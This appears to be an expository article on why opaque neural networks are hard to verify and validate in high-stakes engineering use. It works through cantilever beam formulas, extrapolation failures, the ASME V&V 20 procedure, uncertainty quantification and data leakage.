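# Interpretable and validated models in science and engineering, and the limits on opaque models in high-stakes use

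## The argument for models that can be understood and validated

In science and engineering, a model is a set of equations or a computer program that takes facts about a system and predicts something about it, such as the sag of a bridge under traffic or the course of a storm. For a long time, people built most of their models from stated laws, and they could explain why such a model gave its answer and estimate how wrong the answer might be. To build a neural network, engineers instead set up a flexible formula with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the outputs match recorded examples. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, call the older approach deductive and the newer one inductive. A physics-based model uses equations derived from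 laws such as the conservation of mass and energy, whereas a learned model uses relationships found in data, which may not be causal.

Neural networks often predict better than the models they replace, or about as well but much faster. People disagree about whether that justifies using them when a wrong prediction can bring down an aircraft or keep someone in prison. The case against relying on them starts from the argument that engineers can understand and validate an ordinary formula in ways they cannot with a network.

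### One beam, two models

Take a cantilever, a bar with one end fixed in a wall and a weight hanging from the other. Engineers predict how far the tip drops with the formula

δ = FL³ / (3EI)

where F is the weight, L the length of the bar, E the stiffness of its material, and I a number for how well the shape of its cross-section resists bending. A Cambridge teaching page, DoITPoMS's *Beam deflections from applied bending moments*, derives it in a few lines. At a distance x from the wall the weight produces a bending moment F(L − x). That moment equals EI times the curvature of the bar, and for a gently bent bar the curvature is the second derivative of the deflection y, so EI·y″ = F(L − x). Integrating twice, on the condition that the bar neither moves nor tilts at the wall, gives y = Fx²(3L − x)/(6EI). Setting x = L gives the formula.

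An engineer can see from the formula how the bar's dimensions affect how far it drops. The drop is proportional to the cube of the length, so a bar twice as long drops eight times as far. For a rectangular bar, I = bh³/12, where b is the width and h is the depth, so doubling the depth cuts the drop to an eighth, while doubling the width only halves it.

The limits of the formula come from its derivation, and engineers know them too. The online textbook chapter *Beam theory* gives four assumptions: the deformations are small, the material is linearly elastic, its sideways contraction under tension is negligible, and every cross-section stays flat and at right angles to the beam's axis. The last one does the real work, because it reduces a three-dimensional problem to one equation in one variable. It is also false. It rules out any shearing of the cross-section, although the beam cannot be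 in equilibrium without a shear force wherever the bending moment varies. In a slender beam this hardly matters. The correction grows with the square of the ratio of depth to length, and the chapter puts it at a few percent for a beam ten times as long as it is deep and close to thirty percent for one only three times as long. (For a rectangular steel cantilever with the weight at its tip, the chapter's equations give less, just under 1 percent and about 9 percent.)

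If the tip of a real bar drops further than the formula predicts, there are only a few likely causes. The bar may be too short for its thickness, the metal may have passed its elastic limit, or the wall may have given way a little. An engineer can check each of these separately. If the bar is too short, the engineer can use the Timoshenko-Ehrenfest theory, which still assumes that cross-sections stay flat but no longer assumes that they stay at right angles to the bar's centerline.

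Now suppose an engineer trains a neural network on a laboratory's measurements of several thousand cantilevers, with the load, dimensions and material as inputs and the drop as output. The network passes the inputs through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, most simply the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Within the measured range, the network may well predict the drop more accurately than the formula, because the measurements include the effects of shear and the yielding of the wall, which the formula leaves out. But no weight in the network represents the cube of the length, and the engineer can't trace a wrong prediction to a failed assumption about bending, because the engineer made no such assumption.

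The trouble is worse outside the measured range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. All of them fitted the training range almost exactly and left the curve just beyond it. A ReLU network continues in a straight line at roughly the slope the curve had at the edge, which by their approximation gives about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, which saturate, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is standard in modern language models, stayed close to the curve for a while, but at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Nothing in the outputs indicated these errors, because a network performs the same operation far from its training data as near it.

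ReLU networks generally extrapolate in straight lines. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a two-layer network, in the idealised limit of infinite width, approaches a linear function along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became almost perfectly linear nearly as soon as they left the training range. A straight line that continues the cantilever's cubic curve runs below it, so the network would unsafely underestimate the sag of bars longer than any in the records.

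Xu and colleagues also proved that such networks can extrapolate correctly when the true function is linear and the training data cover all directions. The beam formula is linear in logarithms (log δ equals log F plus three times log L, minus the remaining terms), so a network trained on logarithms has a fair chance of getting long bars right. But an engineer who takes logarithms already knows, or has guessed, that bending follows a power law, so the extrapolation depends on knowledge of the mechanism that a person supplied.

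Examples from mechanics are less artificial. *A new family of Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks towards automated model discovery* (2022) fitted six conventional networks to benchmark measurements of stretched rubber. All six described the data very well up to a stretch of eight times the original length, but predicted poorly beyond it. *Probabilistic Deep Learning for Real-Time Large Deformation Simulations* (2021) used a network as a surrogate model, a fast learned substitute for a computationally demanding simulation, to predict how a two-dimensional beam deforms. The network was trained on forces between −2.5 and 2.5 newtons and tested on forces between −8 and 8 newtons. Its predictions drifted from the simulation's outside the training range. Its estimate of its own uncertainty tended to grow there too, which is encouraging, but such estimates can't be counted on. In a test on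 a wave-like function, Rocha and colleagues found that ensembles of networks (several networks trained separately, with the spread of their predictions used to measure uncertainty) made wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty far from the data.

The straight-line result does not cover every network. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about runaway errors to networks that predict an unbounded number and do not rescale their signals internally. They cite other work in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, drift towards a constant that is roughly the best single guess for all the training data. They think this may be the more dangerous failure, because a middling answer looks less suspicious than an absurd one.

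### Readable, validated, reliable

A model is interpretable if people can follow how its inputs produce its output. It is opaque if they cannot follow its computation well enough to say why it gives an output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability can serve every field. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she says only that the builder of an interpretable model usually restricts its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the domain, for instance that risk must rise with a certain variable.

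People validate a model by comparing its predictions with independent observations and judging whether it is accurate enough for a stated use over a stated range of conditions, called its domain of use. Before that, they verify it by checking that the program solves its equations correctly. A model is reliable if it gives good enough answers in the conditions where it is used, whether or not anyone has shown that it will.

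A model can easily have some of these properties without the others. The beam formula is readable, and engineers have validated it for slender beams, but it is unreliable for a stubby bracket. The cantilever network could pass a thorough validation within the laboratory's range and still be unreadable. A model can also be reliable without anyone having grounds to say so. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on the function |x| recovers it and extrapolates with almost no error, because such a network can represent two straight lines exactly. Inside the training range, its fit looks much like that of the network that failed on x², so only somebody who knows the true function can tell which of the two will be accurate outside that range.

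### Opacity and its sources

Philosophers were writing about the opacity of computer simulations before neural networks became common. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque because the computations are too fast and too long for any human to examine and justify every step.

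*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) points out that the definition leaves unclear which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at each moment, a scientist can inspect them, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each of them matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This notion seems more useful because it allows one method to be more opaque than another.

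By that standard, many physics-based models are partly opaque. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that the simulations astronomers use for the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are partly opaque, even though they come from established theories of gravity and fluids. Their opacity comes from the limits of what anyone understands about the source. Any difference in transparency between scientific models and machine learning is therefore one of degree.

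Models can still differ greatly in how opaque they are. The programmer of a climate simulation can say what each variable stands for, such as pressure or humidity, and which law connects them. Anyone with access to a network can inspect all its weights, but according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the features it has learned are not readily interpretable. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses Humphreys's later term for this, representational opacity, and gives an example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who helps to build a conventional model from brain scans chooses quantities that mean something in the field, such as cortical thickness. A deep network forms its own intermediate quantities, and often nobody has a method for working out what they refer to.

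Rudin distinguishes two reasons a model can be opaque: it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner keeps it secret. Her main example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, adds a third source of opacity, the technical illiteracy of the people affected. A court order or a procurement rule can end secrecy, but disclosure does not make a large network understandable. The argument below concerns opacity caused by complexity.

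### What makes a use high-stakes

Rudin works from cases in which people were wrongly denied parole, dangerous defendants were released on bail, and a model rated badly polluted air as safe to breathe. The obvious common element is severity, the amount of harm a wrong output can do. Regulators build their rules around severity by setting assurance levels, which require more rigour as the consequences of failure increase. At the demanding levels, aviation rules require developers to trace software back to written requirements.

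It also matters whether a model's errors can be reversed. A user can retrieve a message wrongly marked as spam, but nobody can undo a structural collapse or a wrong dose of radiation. When errors are reversible, an organisation can learn from them, and trial and error is a legitimate way to find out how well a model works.

People can learn from a model's errors only if they find out about them, and in many serious uses feedback is rare or late. Jakeman and colleagues use the example of a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, built to forecast the loss of ice by 2100. Anyone who plans sea defences using that forecast will have built them long before anyone can check it. In other settings, the decision itself prevents the check. A judge who detains a defendant because of a risk score never learns whether that person would have offended if released, so mistaken predictions of offending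 go undetected. A hurricane forecast also affects many lives, but forecasters find out within days how good it was. The argument against opaque models is strongest where harm is severe and irreversible and feedback is scarce.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. High-stakes uses put models into conditions in which nobody has tested them.
2. Confidence in a model under such conditions needs either a known mechanism that still holds there, or evidence that covers those conditions.
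3. An opaque model supplies no known mechanism.
4. For many high-stakes uses, evidence that covers the untested conditions is unobtainable.
5. No model should carry a high-stakes decision alone where people lack grounds for confidence in it.
6. So, in those uses, an opaque model should not carry the decision alone.

The conclusion still allows an opaque model to make proposals if something else decides whether to accept them, and it does not apply to uses where the fourth premise fails. Nor does it imply that interpretable models are safe, since a known mechanism may be the wrong one. Rudin accepts a similar conclusion and adds that following it sacrifices little, because interpretable models are often just as accurate.

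Jakeman and colleagues support the first premise with a remark by the engineer Leonard Schwer that people develop models to predict cases for which no experiment could or would be done. Data also become scarcer from calibration to validation to prediction. For the glacier, there are plentiful measurements of surface speed to calibrate the model, a decade of observations to validate it, and none from 2100. Critics who reject this premise propose stating the model's domain of use, monitoring its inputs, and switching it off when they leave that domain. This would be easy for the cantilever network, which has only a handful of inputs to compare with the laboratory's ranges. It is much harder to say whether a camera image with a million pixels falls within the domain, or to notice a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in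 use.

Reliabilist philosophers reject the second premise, at least as it stands. They hold that if a process has produced trustworthy results most of the time, we are justified in believing its results even if nobody understands it, much as people trusted microscopes before they had a full theory of them. Rocha and colleagues, by contrast, may demand too much. They argue that a model generalises beyond its training data only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data, so good performance within that data's range, however extensive, is no substitute for the right mechanism.

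Researchers object to the third premise in two ways. Some expect to recover a mechanism after training through a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces. Others argue that if scientists may rely on climate simulations that nobody can follow from end to end, opacity alone cannot disqualify a network. A defender can reply that a simulation still rests on laws that people can state and test one by one, but must then explain how much opacity is too much.

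Jakeman and colleagues give some support to the fourth premise. They write that the hardest error to estimate is the gap between a model's structure and reality, because experiments rarely cover all conditions of use. They report progress on this for hybrid models, which embed a learned part in trusted physical equations, but still see a need for significant research on purely learned models. Opponents of the premise mostly offer techniques for checking models. A formal proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried, and a second method can check an output independently. Doboszewski and Elder would trust learned imaging algorithms in black hole astronomy only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the algorithms interpretable.

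The fifth premise looks like common sense, but clinicians and engineers with a deadline tend to object to it. Somebody or something has to make the decision. If the network makes fewer serious mistakes than the alternative, whether that is a cruder model or a tired person at the end of a shift, not using it also does harm.

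## How verification and validation work, and what changes when the model is learned

A prediction can be wrong even when engineers understand the equation behind it. They can solve the cantilever on paper, but for an aircraft wing or a cooling pipe they need a program that solves the equations approximately. The program may contain mistakes, the approximation may be too coarse, and the equations may leave something out. Over several decades, engineers have developed a procedure for measuring these errors separately. Verification checks the program and the approximation, and validation checks the equations. This separation is useful because each kind of error has its own remedy, but engineers largely lose it when the model is learned.

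### Checking the program

A simulation program typically divides an object into a mesh of small cells and replaces the derivatives in the equations with differences between values in neighbouring cells. To check that the program does this correctly, a programmer needs a problem with a known exact answer, and such problems are scarce. Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, notes that even the Navier-Stokes equations for smooth fluid flow have known exact solutions only in the most trivial cases.

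Programmers get round this with the method of manufactured solutions: they choose the answer first and then work out which problem it solves. Take a cantilever that bends so far that its curvature no longer equals the second derivative of the deflection. The exact equation is

EI·y″ / (1 + y′²)^(3/2) = M(x)

where M is the bending moment. The programmer picks y = 1 − cos x, a shape that neither moves nor tilts at the wall. Its derivatives are y′ = sin x and y″ = cos x, so the moment that produces it is M(x) = EI·cos x / (1 + sin²x)^(3/2). The programmer gives the program this moment and checks whether it returns 1 − cos x. No weight hung on a real bar would produce such a moment, but that is irrelevant to a test of the mathematics. Freitas even prefers unrealistic solutions, because in realistic ones some terms of the equation are often so small that nobody would notice a mistake in them.

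The program's error must be small and must also shrink at the expected rate as the mesh gets finer. On a fine enough mesh, the error should be about C·hᵖ, where h is the cell size, C is a constant, and p is the order of the method, which the programmer can derive beforehand. For a second-order method, halving h should cut the error to a quarter. The programmer therefore runs the test on successively finer meshes and calculates the order from the errors. If the error falls from 0.08 to 0.02 when h halves, the observed order is log(0.08/0.02)/log 2 = 2.

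If theory predicts an order of 2 and the programmer observes 1, the code may contain a mistake, but Freitas also lists a mesh that is still too coarse, unsuitable boundary conditions and an iterative solver that stopped too early as possible causes. The expected order also depends on the problem. According to *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, a second-order fluid solver should show an order of 2 when the flow develops no shock, and on extremely fine meshes rounding errors eventually dominate the total error.

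### Estimating the error of one calculation

In a real application there is no exact answer to compare with, so engineers have to estimate the error. They call this solution verification, and a common method is Richardson extrapolation. Suppose a program calculates some quantity on three meshes, halving the cell size each time, and gets 0.945, 0.965 and 0.970. The method assumes that each result equals the exact solution of the equations, F, plus C·hᵖ. Subtracting neighbouring results removes F, and dividing the differences removes C:

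(0.965 − 0.945) / (0.970 − 0.965) = 0.020 / 0.005 = 4 = 2ᵖ

So p = 2. The remaining error is the last difference divided by 2ᵖ − 1, which gives

F ≈ 0.970 + 0.005/3 ≈ 0.9717

The result on the finest mesh is therefore off by about 0.0017, or 0.2 percent. There is good reason to believe this estimate, because the three results reproduce the method's theoretical second order. If they had given an order of 0.6, it would make sense to refine the mesh further. Freitas treats the plain estimate as a band with only a 50 percent chance of containing the error. To reach about 95 percent, engineers multiply it by a safety factor. A factor of 1.25, for example, would widen the band from 0.0017 to 0.0021.

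### Comparing the simulation with an experiment

Neither check involves any measurement, so a fully verified program may still solve the wrong equations. For fluid flow and heat transfer, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has standardised the comparison with experiments. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), or V&V 20, starts from the comparison error

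E = S − D

where S is the simulated value and D the measured one. Freitas, who was vice-chairman of the committee behind the standard, explains the next step. The simulation can miss the true value because of its physical assumptions (δ_model), its mesh and numerical solution (δ_num) or its inputs (δ_input), and the measurement has an error of its own (δ_D). The true value cancels out, leaving

δ_model = E − δ_num − δ_input + δ_D

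Nobody knows the last three errors, but engineers can estimate a standard uncertainty for each. The numerical one comes from mesh refinement, the input one from varying the inputs, and the data one from an analysis of the experiment. If the errors are independent, the combined validation uncertainty is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

and the model error should lie within E ± u_val.

Say a simulation gives 102 and the experiment gives 100, with numerical, input and data uncertainties of 1, 2 and 2. Then E = 2 and u_val = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, which places the model error between −1 and 5. The model may be right, or it may predict up to 1 too little or 5 too much. The standard attaches no fixed probability to this interval. Its worked example, a finned-tube heat exchanger, assumes Gaussian errors and uses twice u_val for a 95 percent interval. Here that would give −4 to 8.

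The calculation also shows where more work would help. A perfect mesh would only reduce u_val from 3 to 2.8. Better inputs and instruments, with uncertainties of 1 each, would reduce it to 1.7. If E stayed at 2, the interval would run from 0.3 to 3.7, and the engineer could conclude that the model's predictions are too high. The next step would be to look for missing physics. The standard repeats its heat exchanger example with a model that includes the thermal contact between fin and tube.

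Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that this procedure estimates the model error and does not produce a pass or fail result. Somebody still has to decide how much error is acceptable for a particular use.

The procedure also applies only at points where an experiment has been run. Hills (2010) explains in *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation* that accuracy at any other point is outside the standard's scope and is a matter of engineering judgment. A planned supplement would help a little. In *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression*, Peltier, Ghia and colleagues fit trends to the upper and lower limits of the model error at the tested points, extend both trends to the point of interest, and widen the resulting range to account for uncertainty in the fit and in the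 new simulation.

So extrapolation is a weak spot for physics-based models too, but an engineer can judge the extrapolation by examining the model's assumptions. Energy is conserved at 300 degrees just as it is at 200, and the engineer can ask which of the other assumptions might fail in between.

### What breaks when the model is learned

An engineer can calculate E for a neural network exactly as for a simulation, but E is harder to interpret. Jakeman and colleagues identify three obstacles to verifying a network. First, outside some special classes of problem, nobody knows how fast its error should fall. Second, an engineer can refine a mesh by halving its cell size, but there is no general rule for how much wider or deeper to make a network as the data grow. Third, the error often plateaus because training gets stuck at a local optimum.

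Suppose the cantilever network has an average error of 3.0 percent after training on 1,000 records, 2.0 percent on 2,000 and 1.9 percent on 4,000. Richardson's formula then gives an order of about 3.3, but there is no theoretical value to check it against. Training also starts from random weights, so with another seed the last figure might be 2.2 percent. The error would then rise between 2,000 and 4,000 records, and the formula would give no usable order. A different sample of 4,000 records would also change the figure.

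As substitutes, Jakeman and colleagues suggest that developers retrain the network on different samples and from different seeds, and report how much the error varies. Developers can also imitate a manufactured solution by generating data from a network with known random weights and checking whether training recovers those weights or at least the same predictions. These tests can expose gross faults, but they don't give a predicted rate to compare the results with, so a bug that slightly reduces accuracy looks much like a shortage of data. Ordinary software testing also helps less, because every training run produces new decision logic that no programmer wrote.

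Jakeman and colleagues consider convergence tests feasible for some learned models, such as polynomial expansions and Gaussian processes, which predict from correlations between nearby data points. Fitting a polynomial involves no optimisation error beyond the limits of the computer's precision. Convergence is therefore hardest to test for the large, flexible neural networks that people most want to use.

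A learned model also adds sources of uncertainty. Numerical, input, parameter and structural errors remain, and Jakeman and colleagues add sampling error, which comes from training on finite and noisy data, and optimisation error, the gap between the weights that training found and the best ones. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, divide the uncertainty of a learned model into noise in the data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable architecture and the randomness of training. They add that engineers can usually only measure these together. An engineer who finds that a network is 4 percent off therefore can't tell from that figure whether to collect more data, change the architecture or train again.

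Engineers have no reliable estimate of a purely learned model's structural error when it extrapolates, and even the regression in the planned ASME supplement could mislead badly. The network trained on x² had near-zero errors between −3 and 3, so a trend fitted to them would predict almost no error at x = 6, where the network was off by about 9.

### Why cross-validation is not validation

Machine learning developers routinely check their models against data, and one common method is cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, a developer splits the data into five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test set. The average error across the five tests estimates how well the model predicts new cases of the same kind as the training data.

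Jakeman and colleagues distinguish this from validation in the engineering sense, which needs independent observations and a standard of accuracy set by the model's purpose. In the cantilever laboratory, all five parts of the data come from the same bars, instruments and slightly yielding wall. A sensor that reads 3 percent high does so in every part, so a network that reproduces the error gets an excellent score. An engineer who wants to use the network for balconies needs to test it against measurements from real balconies.

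Cross-validation is even further from classical validation when the model is a surrogate. The training data come from a simulation, so cross-validation compares the network only with that simulation, not with nature. This is closer to what the classical procedure calls solution verification.

Machine learning developers and engineers also use the word "validation" differently, which adds to the confusion. Wu and colleagues note that machine learning developers use "validation data" to choose settings such as the number of layers, and keep separate "test data" for the final check. Engineers would regard only the final check as anything like validation. Jakeman and colleagues consider this check insufficient even for verification, because a single test score doesn't show how the error would change with more data or a larger network.

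### A glacier in four domains

Jakeman and colleagues show what a fuller procedure would involve, using the example of a Humboldt Glacier model loosely based on a study by QiZhi He and coworkers. The most accurate equations for ice flow take a lot of computation to solve, so modellers often use a simplified version called the shallow-shelf approximation. QiZhi He's team ran a simulation using this approximation and trained a network on the results. The network returns the glacier's velocity, given the thickness of the ice and its friction against the ground.

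In the verification domain, the modellers test the program on manufactured solutions and then on more realistic benchmark ice sheets. These tests only compare calculations with other calculations, so a network that passes them all reproduces the shallow-shelf approximation, including any errors in how that approximation describes ice.

Calibration fits the model to observations of the real glacier. Nobody can measure the friction under the ice directly, so the modellers search for the friction that makes the model reproduce the observed surface velocities. During this search, they change only the network's inputs and keep its weights fixed. Jakeman and colleagues recommend a Bayesian search, which returns a range of plausible frictions rather than a single best one, so the modellers can later run the forecast for many of them.

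To validate the model, the modellers predict how fast the grounding line, where the ice lifts off the ground and begins to float, has moved over the last decade. They did not use this rate to calibrate the model. The application domain is the change in the glacier's mass by 2100. Users might accept a forecast only if its uncertainty is within 1 percent of the mean, but they have to judge this from calculated uncertainties.

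The same sequence of domains applies to a physics-based model. The network carries an additional risk that the ice of 2100 will be thinner than in any of its training simulations, or will slide differently. Its developers can reduce that risk by training it on simulations of a wide range of future conditions, which is an advantage of surrogates over networks trained only on measurements. But they need to know what range to cover.

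Jakeman and colleagues turn this procedure into 16 recommendations. The table groups them by the weakness each is meant to repair.

| Weakness | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Users may apply the model outside its purpose or range | State the purpose and prior knowledge; specify the four domains; choose the outputs that matter; validate against the requirements of the use |
| No known convergence rate | Test the code on idealised problems; test accuracy on realistic benchmarks; measure sensitivity to seeds and other training choices |
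| The model inherits faults from its data | Document the data and their effects; document how they were processed |
| Others cannot reconstruct how developers built the model | Document the choice of model structure; document the choice of settings; test the software and make results reproducible |
| Unknown error in predictions | Calibrate probabilistically; quantify all uncertainties in the application domain |
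| No evident reason to prefer or believe the model | Compare it with alternatives; explain how it makes predictions |

Many of these recommendations are for developers to document what they did. This would help, since Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 highly cited environmental papers in which only 19.6 percent used a formal method to choose their models' settings. They also report that many papers claim superiority over weak baselines. But documentation can't make up for the lack of a convergence theory. The recommendations that address this gap are to measure how much a network's error varies, which is useful, but a network can give nearly the same wrong answer whichever random seed it is trained from.

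### Error bars for a reactor

Engineers who can't separate the sources of a network's error can still try to estimate the total. Nuclear engineers have quantified the uncertainty of physical simulations since the late 1980s. Yet Wu and colleagues found that most nuclear studies that used learned surrogates for this left out the surrogate's own uncertainty.

They compare five methods, including the following four. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers repeat a prediction many times, switching off a new random selection of the network's units each time, and use the spread of the results to estimate uncertainty. A deep ensemble is several networks trained from different random starts, each predicting a value and its scatter. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. A Gaussian process gives a variance with every prediction.

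Conformal prediction, the fifth method, works with any model and mathematically guarantees a minimum probability that its intervals contain the true value. In the simplest version, engineers set aside n measurements not used in training and record how far the model misses each one. For 95 percent coverage, they sort the misses from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 measurements, that is the 95th smallest. If that miss is 0.4 millimetres, the true value will be within 0.4 millimetres of a new prediction with at least 95 percent probability.

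The proof makes no assumption about the model or the distribution of its errors, but it does require the new case to be exchangeable with the 99. This means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, as when all are random draws from one population. A bar longer than any in the laboratory breaks that condition, so the guarantee does not cover the cases where engineers most need it. The simple form also gives every prediction an interval of the same width. A refinement scales the width by a second model's estimate of the likely size of the error at each point.

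Wu and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial data with known uncertainty. They drew 1,000 points around a wavy curve, with scatter ten times as large in the middle of the range as at its ends. Dropout, the Gaussian process and simple conformal prediction all gave bands of nearly constant width, and the Bayesian network adapted only slightly to the changing scatter. Deep ensembles and the refined conformal method, when built on decision trees, came closest to the true scatter. Error bars, like predictions, depend on a model's assumptions. The Gaussian process did poorly, even though the data came from one, because the researchers had set it up to assume constant scatter.

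They then used measurements from SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa, where operators had irradiated copper wires along the fuel assemblies to record how the neutron flux varies with height. The networks predicted the detector count from the height and the control rod position. The measurements had a statistical error of about 7 percent, and the recorded rod positions were spread unevenly over only about 100 of a possible 600 millimetres.

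For the two fuel assemblies that Wu and colleagues present, dropout, the ensemble and the Bayesian network all predicted the measured profile closely. The ensemble had the narrowest 95 percent bands and dropout the widest, with the Bayesian network in between. The researchers suggest that the ensemble may underestimate the uncertainty where the flux varies strongly, and that dropout may overestimate it where the flux is stable. Nobody knows the correct width, so this case can't show which method is right, and a safety engineer would get a different margin from each.

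Neither example tests extrapolation much. The artificial data covered the whole range, and in the reactor example Wu and colleagues judged the contribution from extrapolation and gaps in the data to be small. Good results in these examples therefore do not resolve the earlier concern about ensembles that gave wrong predictions with high confidence far from their data.

### ASME's unfinished work on machine learning

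ASME, which wrote V&V 20, has not yet published an agreed procedure for verifying and validating learned models. It has a subcommittee for the subject, VVUQ 70, but the catalogue it issued in March lists 11 standards and guides, none of them devoted to machine learning (ASME, 2026). The 11 include a framework for medical devices that supports submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration. The subcommittee met in May, before a symposium whose programme included a session on machine learning models (ASME, 2026).

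The subcommittee has shifted its priority to a framework for assessing the credibility of learned models, according to its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who also worked on the SAFARI-1 paper. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Kaizer asks why such models should need special treatment, given that engineers have fitted formulas to data for over a century. He proposes a single framework that treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people know more than they could learn from the current data. The framework covers only models that predict physical values.

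Kaizer also objects that existing frameworks rely on experience and expert judgment, and so may miss new kinds of error. He starts from axioms that must hold for any credible model and asks whether the evidence for each is reasonable. This could make an assessment more complete, but it would not supply the evidence. Where an axiom concerns accuracy outside the data, an assessor will face the same gap as Jakeman and colleagues.

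Some organisations have acted on their own. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* describes how Sandia National Laboratories has adapted its credibility process for simulations to machine learning. Reviewers now start by asking whether the data represent the population in question. They also ask which physical phenomena the model must preserve.

### What physics-informed and hybrid models keep

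Engineers can avoid some of these problems by not asking a network to learn what they already know. A physics-informed neural network has the governing equation in its training objective. For the gently bent cantilever, the network would represent the deflection y(x), and training would reduce the residual

r(x) = EI·y″ − F(L − x)

at many points along the bar, together with any movement or tilt at the wall. The network can learn from the equation alone, without a single measurement.

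Some of the classical guarantees still hold. Engineers know which equation the network is meant to satisfy, can test the program on manufactured solutions, and can calculate the residual at any point. For this simple equation, a bound on the residual also bounds the error. If the bar neither moves nor tilts at the wall and the residual nowhere exceeds ε, integrating twice shows that the error at the tip is at most εL²/(2EI). A residual of up to 1 percent of the largest bending moment, FL, therefore means an error of at most 1.5 percent in the tip's drop.

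Training only makes the equation's residual small at the sampled points, without forcing it to zero anywhere. The network therefore satisfies the law only approximately, and quantities such as mass and energy may not balance exactly. Optimisation error remains, and for complicated nonlinear equations a small residual need not mean a small error. The network also inherits the theory's errors. For example, a network trained to satisfy an equation that ignores shear will ignore shear too.

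Engineers can guarantee some properties by building them into the model's form. If they write the deflection as y = x²·N(x), where N is the network's output, the predicted bar can neither move nor tilt at the wall, whatever the network's weights. The guarantee holds for any input, including those far from the training data, but it covers only the property they built in.

More of the usual verification still applies to a hybrid model, in which an ordinary solver solves the equations and a network supplies one part, often a material law or the effect of turbulence too fine for the mesh. For example, a cantilever program might calculate the forces from mechanics and use a network only for how the metal stretches under stress. The forces would then balance regardless of what the network returns. After training, the network is a fixed function in the equations, so engineers can refine the mesh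 and estimate the numerical error as usual, provided the function is smooth enough.

Extrapolation also improves. A bar longer than any in the laboratory doesn't take the network outside its training data if the metal is stretched no further than before, because the solver handles the length. Engineers still have to validate the material law, which is as doubtful beyond the measured stresses as any other learned function. Limiting the learned part to the material law helps explain the progress that Jakeman and colleagues report on extrapolation error for hybrids.

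How much of a conventional solver's accuracy a hybrid model keeps depends on which part the network replaces. If the network only supplies a first guess that an exact solver then corrects, the solver's accuracy is unaffected. In the glacier model from He's team, a conventional solver still uses conservation of mass to calculate how the ice thickness changes. But the network replaces the force-balance calculation that determines the ice velocity, and the solver cannot correct errors in that velocity.

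## What testing on data can and cannot show

Engineers who cannot verify a neural network as they would a simulation can still test it on many cases and count the errors. Developers judge most learned models this way, and it requires no understanding of what happens inside the model. But a good result can mislead them if the test cases don't resemble the ones the model receives in use, or if there are too few to reveal a rare but serious failure.

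### Leakage between training and test data

Suppose the cantilever laboratory hangs ten different weights on each of its bars, and a developer then splits the measurements at random into training and test data. Almost every bar will have measurements in both sets. The network can learn from the training data that the bar of exactly 412 millimetres sags more than it should, perhaps because of a flaw in its steel, and this helps it predict the test measurements of the same bar. That knowledge doesn't help with a new bar, so the test score overstates how well the network predicts the sag of new bars.

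Researchers call this leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts that arises from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. Four of the eight types they distinguish come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, leaving duplicates in both sets, preparing both sets together, and using both to choose the model's inputs.

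Using test data to choose a model's inputs is an easy mistake to overlook. If a researcher takes 5,000 measurements of each of 50 patients, some will match the diagnoses by chance, even if none is related to the disease. If the researcher then uses all 50 patients to select the best twenty measurements, those twenty will also match the diagnoses of the patients used to test the model, because the selection used their data too. The model can then pass its test even though its inputs are unrelated to the disease.

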